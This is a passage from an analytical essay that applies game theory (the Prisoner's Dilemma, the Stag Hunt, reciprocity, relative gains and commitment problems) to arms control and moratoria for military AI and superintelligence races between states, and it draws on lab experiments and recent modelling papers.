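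That last step is doubtful. How confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back depends on what it loses by racing against a restrained rival (R minus T) and what it loses by holding back against a racing one (P minus S). In the Stag Hunt above, the two losses were equal, so a 50% chance of restraint was enough. But the premise that makes racing dangerous also makes misplaced trust very harmful. If a decisive military advantage lowers S from −2.5 to −12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the state needs to be about 95% sure of its rival's restraint.

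An example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It also regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States would then build. Given the 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on other dangers, such as war, which the example leaves out.

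Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a formal model to find when a moratorium would be in each state's interest. A state either pauses, which makes its work completely safe but slower, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe does damage *C* to each state. If the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

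Suppose the rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6, so neither state then wants to break a joint pause. Pausing is the better choice against a racing rival only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *C* is below about 1.6 and a Stag Hunt when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

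Unequal rivals can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will pause whatever the laggard does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because it has little chance of winning any other way.

A smaller prize makes a stable pause easier to sustain. When losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for a stable pause between equals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Lowering the assumed risk from 15% to 5% raises the threshold to about 2.9. The lower figure is roughly the median forecast for human extinction that Roussel and colleagues mention, but they chose 15% because AI researchers in surveys give higher odds to catastrophes short of extinction.

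The result depends most on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. A government that considers domination by its rival as bad as catastrophe has a *C* of 0, and in this model it races. The United States ranks the two outcomes this way in Katzke and Futerman's example. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows concern about AI, but it doesn't measure whether leaders fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival.

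Their pause is also unusually attractive because it removes all danger and one state still wins. The model also stops when the first state succeeds, although the loser might carry on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race between a leader and a follower under both assumptions. If the race ends when the first state succeeds, a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk of global catastrophe to 7%, compared with 80% when both race at full speed. If the follower still goes through its own burst of rapid progress, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%.

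In the same simulation, a leader has some reason to slow down even without an agreement. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk to 29% if the leader pauses alone and to 27% if both pause. If the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, the follower can overtake it, so an agreement is useful mainly for making a pause longer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues. In its model, states keep racing as the risk of catastrophe rises, and the higher risk widens the "suicide region", where states deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it. Waiting is worth very little because the winner takes nearly everything. The two models seem to differ over what a state can expect if it waits. Roussel and colleagues allow for a rival that also waits, after which one of the two wins safely. If waiting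 instead lets the rival take the prize and possibly cause the disaster, a state faces the danger either way, so the danger gives it no reason to stop.

Other recent models fall on both sides. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares states' strategies under different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. Perpetual racing is the only stable outcome under some conditions, but under others the threat of a future race can support restraint now. The paper suggests this might also apply to the United States and China.

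None of these models measures a government's preferences, so they can show only what leaders would have to believe for a moratorium to hold. Their conclusions depend on the risk of a catastrophe that all sides would share, so they do not apply to drones or targeting software, which lack that risk. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and they would leave autonomous drones to a separate agreement.

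### Changing the payoffs

Governments can also change the game, for example by making it less dangerous to be the only one holding back. Jervis observed that a state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before it responds. Americans disagreed about whether they had that security when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to cope if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach to advanced AI, in which the United States would become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI, whoever wins the race. But Jervis warned that a state so secure that it no longer fears a breakdown in cooperation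 can threaten others safely, and that its rivals will arm in response.

A state can also reduce what it would gain by cheating. Oye's examples include publicising an agreement, which makes breaking it more embarrassing, and stationing troops on an ally's exposed frontier, where they would be in danger if the state broke its promise. He also borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson, who noticed that firms commit themselves to a deal by buying equipment that is useless outside it. An army that rebuilt its training and command posts around human approval of every strike would lose part of that investment if it abandoned the rule. General-purpose chips don't commit their owner in this way, because the owner can switch them back to military work.

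*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests sharing the prize, and calculates that giving the loser a large enough share would end the incentive to rush. Under anarchy, however, a winner with a decisive military advantage could refuse to hand over that share. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses using threats instead, a form of deterrence in which each state stands ready to sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, so that no state gains by racing alone. The paper acknowledges that a state might have to consider firing missiles at a data centre and so risk nuclear escalation. Such deterrence would replace a Prisoner's Dilemma with a game of Chicken.

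Finally, a government can try to change what its rival believes. In the SALT I talks on nuclear arms, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Oye thought international bodies could also change beliefs by spreading information about cause and effect. For military AI, shared records of accidents might convince both sides that a race is more dangerous than they had assumed. The rival will not believe such lessons if it suspects a trick to slow it down.

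### Bargaining comes before enforcement

All these games offer each side two choices, to cooperate or to defect. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that this leaves out most of what negotiators do. Many agreements are nearly always possible, and states disagree about which to adopt even when they would all prefer some deal to none. They have to bargain over the terms before they can worry about cheating. Suppose two states would benefit from a limit on drone swarms. The one with more drones may want to freeze existing numbers, while the other insists on equal ceilings. Neither is in Deadlock, but they may still go years without an agreement.

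Fearon's model has two stages. In the bargaining stage, each state holds out for the one of two possible deals it prefers, until one state gives way. In the enforcement stage, the states play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. A long shadow of the future helps enforce a deal, but it also gives each state a reason to bargain harder, since it will have to live with the terms for longer.

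If neither side gives way at once, the expected delay in years is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* − *y* is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which leaders discount the future. Fearon took a difference of 1, yearly losses of 5 for each side and a discount rate of 10%. The expected delay is then one year. If leaders care more about the future and discount it by only 2%, the delay rises to five years.

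Fearon noted that long delays are not inevitable in the model, because it also has outcomes in which one side concedes sooner. He also noted that other bargaining models often predict immediate agreement when states can offer compromises between the two deals. Delay can return if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way to show strength.

Fearon applied the idea to the early Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials of the 1950s were in Deadlock, preferring an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon thought they were holding out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.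 Dulles evidently thought a better settlement later was worth the burden of the race. But Evangelista argued that the military chiefs did not see the race as a burden at all, so parts of the same government may have been playing different games.

Later talks fit Fearon's account better. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles with reconnaissance satellites, they could bargain seriously over SALT I, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to include and at what levels. However, Fearon pointed out that this kind of evidence is one-sided. States seldom negotiate seriously unless they expect to be able to enforce the result, so a study of negotiations will miss the cases where fear of cheating kept states from negotiating at all.

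This makes Wagner's advice harder to follow for military AI. When two governments refuse a limit, they may prefer the race, they may think no limit is enforceable, or each may expect its position to improve. American officials who believe they are ahead have a reason to wait for better terms, and so do Chinese officials who believe they are catching up. Offering different terms could help tell these cases apart, because a state that is holding out for better terms should show interest if the offer moves far enough in its favour.

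Time limits may bring agreement sooner. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves have mostly failed, and in the later Uruguay Round even deadlines set by Congress passed without a deal. Fearon's model also implies that states should settle faster on an agreement they expect to be short-lived, since less depends on its terms. A two-year limit on some use of AI might therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, although each side would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

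## How reciprocity can sustain restraint without an enforcer

After two rivals negotiate a limit, each still has a reason to cheat, and no authority will fine them for it. But if they expect to face the same choice many times, each can respond to cheating by refusing to show restraint later. Under some conditions, that threat deters cheating as well as a fine would.

### How much the future has to count

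Suppose both states follow a rule that game theorists call Grim, under which each state holds back until the other arms, then arms forever. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of payoff due one round later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff in the round after that is worth 2.43.

A state that always keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which adds up to

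R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a state that keeps the agreement expects a total payoff of 30, while one that cheats expects 14. At δ = 0.4, a state expects 5 from keeping the agreement and about 5.7 from cheating, so the agreement fails.

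The discount factor combines a government's impatience with its doubts about whether the game will continue. Oye expected leaders in their final term to discount the future more than leaders running for re-election. A known final round undermines cooperation more. Neither state has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both arm. Because they expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this mattered little in world politics, because governments do not generally know which round will be the last. A known final round could matter for a limit with a fixed expiry date, but only if the states expected no further dealings after that date.

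Passing the threshold makes lasting restraint possible without making it likely. If each state expects the other to arm, both will arm at any value of δ. The condition also leaves out S, the payoff from holding back alone, although a state that trusts the wrong rival gets S for at least one round. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to follow Grim or to arm whatever happens. Following Grim is then the better choice only if

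δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

which is 0.6 with the same payoffs. Economists call cooperation that passes this stricter test "risk-dominant".

### When cheating stays hidden

So far the rival has noticed a breach after one round. If it takes *n* rounds to notice and respond, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With δ = 0.9, δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48. Restraint therefore survives a delay of six rounds but not seven.

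| Discount factor | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

A round has no natural length. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, suggested that if a state can respond to its rival within a week, analysts should treat each week as a round. A discount factor of 0.9 a year is about 0.998 a week, so a state gains very little from cheating if its rival responds that quickly. But if a secret programme takes two years to find, the cheating state has its advantage for two years, whether analysts count them as two rounds or 104.

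The condition accounts only for a state's temptation to cheat. The deceived state gets S throughout the delay. If it could lose a war in that time, it may refuse to sign, even if its rival has good reason to comply. How long a state can safely wait depends on the weapon, so inspectors may have less time than the table shows.

### Tit-for-Tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Grim ends all cooperation after a single breach. Tit-for-Tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, in which submitted strategies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The first had 14 participants, all game theorists, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) survey of the experimental literature, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The second had 62 entries,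 some from people who answered announcements in journals for users of small computers.

Tit-for-Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never defects first or more often than the other side. It won on total points because it scored well by cooperating with many other programs, while the aggressive ones did badly against each other.

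The tournaments' conditions favoured reciprocity. In the second tournament, each match had a 99.654% chance of continuing after every round, for an average of about 289 rounds, so future payoffs counted for almost as much as present ones. Every program also had an accurate record of its opponent's moves. The result also depended on which programs entered. In a field of programs that always defect, Tit-for-Tat would lose slightly to each of them.

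Milder punishment also works only if states are more patient. A state facing Tit-for-Tat can alternate between arming and holding back, and so get 5, 0, 5, 0 instead of a steady 3. It does better this way whenever δ is below two-thirds. At a δ of 0.6, for example, Grim would deter a rival that Tit-for-Tat would not.

Reciprocity can also offset the harm that repetition may do to cooperation in Chicken. Oye argued that if one driver credibly threatens to match every refusal to swerve, the prospect of further collisions gives the other driver a reason to swerve now.

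### Mistakes and forgiveness

Governments make mistakes that Axelrod's programs could not. An intelligence agency might take a remotely steered drone for an autonomous one, or a commander might field a system against orders. Two states that both follow Tit-for-Tat handle such errors badly. In this example, A arms by mistake in round 2 and again in round 5:

| Round | State A | State B | Payoffs (A, B) |
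|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Arms by mistake | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Holds back | Arms in reply | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Arms in reply | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Arms by mistake | Arms in reply | 1, 1 |
| 6 | Arms in reply | Arms in reply | 1, 1 |

After the first mistake, the two sides take turns retaliating. The second leads to a full arms race, which lasts until one side holds back by accident. If both sides make independent errors at the same small rate, in the long run they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible combinations of arming and holding back. Each side then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3. Halving the error rate slows the decline but does not change this average.

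Downs and colleagues considered several sources of such trouble in arms races: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and weak control over one's own forces. They used a simple simulation to test how sensitive Tit-for-Tat is to imperfect recognition and control. Their historical examples are arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war, so they can help explain how rivals slowed down but cannot show how often the same errors led to fighting.

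One remedy is Tit-for-Two-Tats, a strategy of retaliating only after two defections in a row, so that a single mistake does not trigger retaliation. But a rival who understands the rule can arm every second round without being punished, averaging a payoff of 4 per round while the patient state averages 1.5.

A state can avoid this by forgiving some defections at random. Suppose it retaliates against each defection with a probability of 75 percent. With δ = 0.9, a rival who arms once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the state retaliates. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.9 × 3, or just over 2, so cheating still leaves the rival slightly worse off. If both sides follow this rule, an accidental feud ends after an average of three retaliations. Forgiving much more than a quarter of defections would make cheating profitable.

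### What laboratory experiments found

Economists test these ideas by having people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether the same pair will play again, and the chance of another round serves as δ.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 New York University undergraduates each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a randomly chosen partner for each game, and earned about $26 on average. In each round, defecting against a cooperative partner earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. The experiment used six versions of the game, which combined a reward of 32, 40 or 48 points for mutual cooperation with a 50% or 75% chance of another round.

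| Reward for mutual cooperation | δ needed for cooperation to be possible | δ needed for it to be risk-dominant | Cooperation rate at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation rate at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 18% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 35% | 76% |

The two versions that met only the first threshold had cooperation rates of 18% and 20%, far below what the players could have achieved. All three versions that also met the second had higher rates, but one reached only 35%. The loss from misplaced trust evidently affects cooperation, even though the basic condition does not include it.

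As students gained experience between the early and late games, the share who cooperated in the opening round fell from 29% to about 6% in the version where theory rules out lasting cooperation. It rose from 47% to 71% in the three versions where cooperation was risk-dominant.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants and found the same pattern. By their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round if lasting cooperation was theoretically possible in that game, compared with 14% if it was not. Most players' choices fitted one of three simple strategies: always defecting, Grim or Tit-for-Tat.

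Other experiments support the view that players cooperate because they expect to play again, not out of kindness. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length and found more cooperation when nobody knew which round would be last. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last, and they cooperated less when it was.

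All these players could see exactly what their partners had done. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber made the game more like international politics by having a computer reverse some moves at random. Their 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory knew when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight, and each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round.

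In games with errors, players cooperated 49 to 61% of the time where theory allowed lasting cooperation, compared with 32% where it did not. They were also much slower to retaliate than players in error-free games, cooperating 63 to 77% of the time in the round after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42%. Few used Tit-for-Tat. More players used cooperative strategies that retaliated only after two or three defections, and these did well wherever lasting cooperation was possible. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, reports that a later replication succeeded.

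Forgiveness did less to protect cooperation when errors were more frequent. In the version with the largest gains from cooperation, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with one error in 16 moves, but only 59% with one in eight. Evans and Sesmero also found less cooperation in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) when random changes in the payoffs made it harder to infer what a partner had done.

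The New York experiment cannot show how often governments would keep an arms agreement. Its students played for $26, knew their payoffs exactly, decided alone and could not be invaded. They also had dozens of practice games, whereas the United States and China cannot rehearse their rivalry with a series of new partners, so the students' first game may be a better guide to governments than their last. In that first game, a longer expected future did not reliably increase cooperation. Students cooperated less at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5 in two of the three payoff settings. Governments do have some advantages over the students, since they can talk to each other, write down what they have agreed and study earlier arms races.

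The experiments are more useful as a check on the theory. If people who know the payoffs and see every move often fail to cooperate when they could, an official should not assume that two governments will cooperate just because δ is high enough. Larger gains from joint restraint, smaller losses from misplaced trust and fewer errors all helped people cooperate, and negotiators can try to bring about each of these.

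### Stable payoffs and a decisive AI advance

Reciprocity works only if the game stays roughly the same from one round to the next, which Oye considered a demanding requirement. States that set military budgets each year come close to meeting it, because one year's spending seldom changes the next year's options much. When attackers have the advantage, a state considering a surprise attack is closer to playing a single-round game, because the attack would change what both sides can do afterwards.

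Military uses of AI fall at different points between these extremes. Buying drones resembles setting a budget, because a rival that finds the other side has exceeded a limit can order more drones of its own. Using a secret software flaw to disable an enemy's air defences is closer to a surprise attack. The extreme case is an AI advance so large that the other side could never catch up or retaliate.

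Even a chance of such an advance can undermine an agreement. Suppose a cheat's rival notices after one round, but there is a probability *p* that the cheat has already gained a lead that makes punishment impossible, and so gets 5 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, a loyal state expects 30, while a cheat expects 14 + 36*p*. Cheating is the better choice if *p* is above 44%. Greater patience helps very little, because the threshold rises only to 50% as δ approaches 1. If a decisive lead yields 20 a round instead of 5, cheating is better once *p* exceeds about 9%.

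Expecting a breakthrough can weaken an agreement even if nobody cheats. Suppose leaders value next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, but also see a 20% chance each year that AI will end the rivalry in its current form. Their effective discount factor δ is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the longest delay in detection that still deters cheating falls from 13 years to two.

A state that achieved a decisive advance would have little reason to fear later retaliation, so for that state the game would be close to single-play. Reciprocity can still support restraint in drones or targeting software, where no single purchase is likely to end the contest. For the most advanced AI, the threat of retaliation may be too weak by itself, and the case for restraint rests more on the shared dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

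Negotiators can also divide a large step into smaller ones. Oye's example, which draws on Thomas Schelling and Axelrod, is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion. Either side might be tempted to cheat in a single exchange, but much less so in a series of small deliveries and payments. States could similarly agree to expand an AI system's military role in stages, with a check before each one. This would work only if no single stage brought a decisive gain.

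### Recognising a defection

A state can reciprocate cooperation only if it can tell cooperation from defection. Secrecy makes this difficult, as does disagreement over what counts as a breach. Oye pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would violate the Basic Principles Agreement, which set out the terms of détente. Each could therefore accuse the other of cheating while believing that it had kept its word.

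Two governments could easily interpret a promise to keep weapons under "human control" differently. One might take it to mean that a person approves every target, and the other that a person can switch the system off. The first government would then see a breach every time the second used the weapon. Forgiveness helps with occasional errors, but it would not help here, because the apparent breach would recur in every round.

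Oye suggested writing down precisely what the parties may and may not do and providing for surveillance. A precise rule also makes retaliation easier to justify at home and abroad. The two remedies are hard to combine for military AI, because the behaviour negotiators most want to define, such as how much a system decides by itself, is often the hardest to observe. A cruder rule about something visible, such as the number of drones at a base, might support reciprocity better.

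### Controlling one's own response

Reciprocity also requires a government to change course when its rival does. Oye suggested that leaders might find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that varies with another state's behaviour, and that this could bias them against conditional strategies. For example, a leader who had persuaded the legislature to fund drones because of China's build-up would have to argue for cutting that funding if the build-up stopped.

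Because arms makers and defence planners resist cancellations but not new orders, a government may match a rival's buildup quickly but its restraint slowly or not at all. To the rival, that government would look much like one that always arms.

Automating the response might solve this problem, since software can follow a conditional rule exactly and contractors can't lobby it. It would also give a cheat less time to profit. But faster responses also bring mistakes closer together. Suppose each side makes one error in 1,000 moves, so one of them errs about once every 500 rounds. If they respond to each other once a day, the first mistake comes after about 16 months on average. If automated cyber defences respond once a second, it comes after about eight minutes, and two systems following Tit-for-Tat could be retaliating against each other before anyone noticed.

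Programmers could make automated response systems more lenient. Participants in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues took only 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move, and many still let a first defection pass, so a fast response can also be a forgiving one. A harder problem is that a government may not know what its own system has done. In the experiment, the computer told participants whenever it had reversed their move, so they could understand why a partner retaliated. A defence ministry that didn't know its software had crossed an agreed line would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. If an agreement relied on automated responses, each government would therefore need reliable records of its own systems' actions as well as evidence about its rival's.

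AI can also affect a response through the advice it gives officials. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, 490 of them Prisoner's Dilemmas, with each model playing against itself. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas on average, but the rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Given only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time. Across all the games, adding a trusted mediator raised by 31 percentage points the share of choices that were best for both sides together. In Chicken, however, crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages first and to 38% when they could sign binding contracts. An official could therefore get opposite advice by changing the model or the wording of the question. Newer models may behave differently, and because every scenario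 is a single round, the results do not show whether a model would recommend retaliation or forgiveness after a rival's breach.

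## When the lead over a rival matters more than the gain

The payoffs so far count only what each state gets for itself. A government may also care how it stands against its rival and, if the rival would gain more from a limit, refuse it even though both would benefit. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988), a realist, raised this objection against Axelrod, Keohane and their colleagues. Realists see survival among possible attackers as a state's main concern.

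A state's relative gains are what it gains compared with its rival. Grieco drew on an earlier realist, Kenneth Waltz, who argued that an insecure state facing a mutually profitable deal must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share could use the difference to damage or destroy the other. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". In his view they fear falling behind because they cannot know what a stronger neighbour will do later, but he did not think that every state wants to come out ahead.

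Grieco's opponents thought the problem arose in fewer cases. Keohane expected it only where states compete for something like status, and Charles Lipson, another theorist of cooperation, expected it only where they deal with each other on security. Military AI is a security matter, so the problem should arise there even on Lipson's view. Grieco remarked that anyone hoping to vindicate the theory of cooperation should test it on military dealings between East and West, where it was least likely to succeed.

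### How a concern for the lead weakens restraint

Let each state value its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's. This *k* is not the one in Richardson's equations, although Grieco compared the two ideas, since both measure how strongly a state reacts to its rival's gains. With the standard payoffs, T stays at 5 because the rival gets 0. R becomes 3 − 3*k*, P becomes 1 − *k* and S becomes −5*k*. The condition under which the threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating is then

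δ ≥ (2 + 3*k*) / (4 + *k*)

| *k* | R | P | S | δ needed | Longest delay in detection that still deters cheating at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.65 | 4 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.78 | 2 rounds |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.89 | 1 round |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1.00 | None |

At *k* = 1, a point gained by the rival hurts a state as much as a point of its own helps, so joint restraint is worth no more to either state than a joint race. Above 1, both states prefer the race and the game is Deadlock. Even at 0.5, the two states would need to discover cheating three times as fast as two states that cared only about their own payoffs.

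The more states care about a rival's gain, the fewer uneven deals they can also agree on. A state accepts a deal only if its own gain exceeds *k* times its rival's. If both have a *k* of 0.5, they can agree on any split between one to two and two to one. If both have a *k* of 0.8, the split has to fall between four to five and five to four.

This formula is harsher than Grieco's own view, because it makes a state welcome its rival's losses even when it is already ahead. A state that minds only being behind would lose *k* for each point by which its rival outscored it. In the standard game, this would lower S and leave T, R and P unchanged. The state would fear being cheated more, though its temptation to cheat would stay the same. At *k* = 1, if it thinks its rival is equally likely to reciprocate or to always arm, it needs a δ of at least 0.8 to cooperate, up from 0.6.

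A negotiator should therefore try to learn whether the rival wants a lead or fears falling behind, since reassurance helps only with the fear. The Pentagon's talk of American dominance in its 2027 budget request suggests that it wants a lead, but officials asking Congress for money might use such language regardless of what they would accept in a negotiation.

### Snidal's and Powell's replies

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a deal offers state A 2 points and state B 4. If A subtracts 0.8 times B's gain from its own, the deal is worth −1.2 and A refuses. Now add a third state, C, which gains nothing, and let A compare itself with the average of its two rivals. That average is 2, so the deal is worth 0.4 and A accepts. A also risks falling behind both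 rivals if it refuses, because B may make the deal with C instead.

Snidal's reply is weaker if Washington and Beijing measure themselves mainly against each other. He accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central. His reply works better for limits aimed at third parties. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests that the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping AI-enabled terror weapons from spreading. Such a deal could leave both better placed against all other actors, even if one gained somewhat more.

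Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt produced by adding shared dangers to a race (T = 2.5, R = 3, P = −2, S = −2.5) partly supports this. It becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once *k* passes about 0.09, so even a mild wish to be ahead brings back the temptation to race alone. But at *k* = 0.5, restraint needs a δ of only 0.47, compared with 0.78 in the standard game, so leaders who fear a common catastrophe can be fairly competitive and still cooperate.

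In Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about their own payoffs, and they worry about a rival's gains only when the rival could use them in a war worth fighting. Suppose a war would transfer 10 points from loser to winner, and a deal gives A 2 points but gives B more, which raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. B would then expect to take 4 points from A by fighting. If each side also loses 1 point by fighting, B attacks, and A loses 5 points on average, more than the 2 it got from the deal. If each side instead loses 6 points by fighting, B stays at peace and A can safely accept the smaller share.

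Neither reply satisfied Grieco. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), he objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. By then the three disagreed mostly about when relative gains matter, which is a more useful question for a negotiator than whether they do.

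Powell's answer is more informative for two nuclear powers. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons have changed intense conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, into auctions, which go to the side willing to run more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a moderate Chinese or American lead in AI should not threaten the other country's survival.

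States can still use force over smaller stakes. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and he notes that American assets in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to missiles. So *k* probably varies between uses of AI within the same rivalry. It should be high for software that finds ships and airfields near Taiwan, and low for software that schedules aircraft repairs. An agreement that starts with repair software would meet less resistance, but it would restrain very little.

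### Promises from a state that expects to grow stronger

A deal that divides gains equally can still fail if one side expects to be much stronger later, because nothing would then stop that side from demanding new terms. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. In one of the paper's cases, the Finns resisted a Soviet demand for some small Finnish islands in 1939, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

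The problem can arise even if neither state cheats. Suppose two equal states, A and B, split 10 disputed points a year evenly, but new technology will let A claim 8 of the 10 from the sixth year on. With δ = 0.9, peace is worth about 32 points to B. It would be worth 50 if A could bind itself to the even split forever. A war now, which B has a 50% chance of winning outright, is also worth 50 to B before its costs. B therefore prefers to fight if the war would cost it less than about 18 points.

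A could persuade B not to fight by conceding more while the two are still equal. If war would reduce B's total by 10 points, giving B 7 of the disputed points in each of the first five years is enough. But if A's advantage will arrive after a single year, even conceding all 10 points that year would leave B with only 28 in total, compared with the 40 it expects from fighting. Compensation can fail just because the shift comes too fast. Forecasts of sudden AI progress therefore make diplomacy harder, even if they are wrong.

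A war between nuclear powers would do far more than 18 points of damage on this scale, so a declining power would more likely turn to sabotage or an arms build-up than to invasion. The exception is a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to stop working. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

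### Why states that could limit arms still pay to deter

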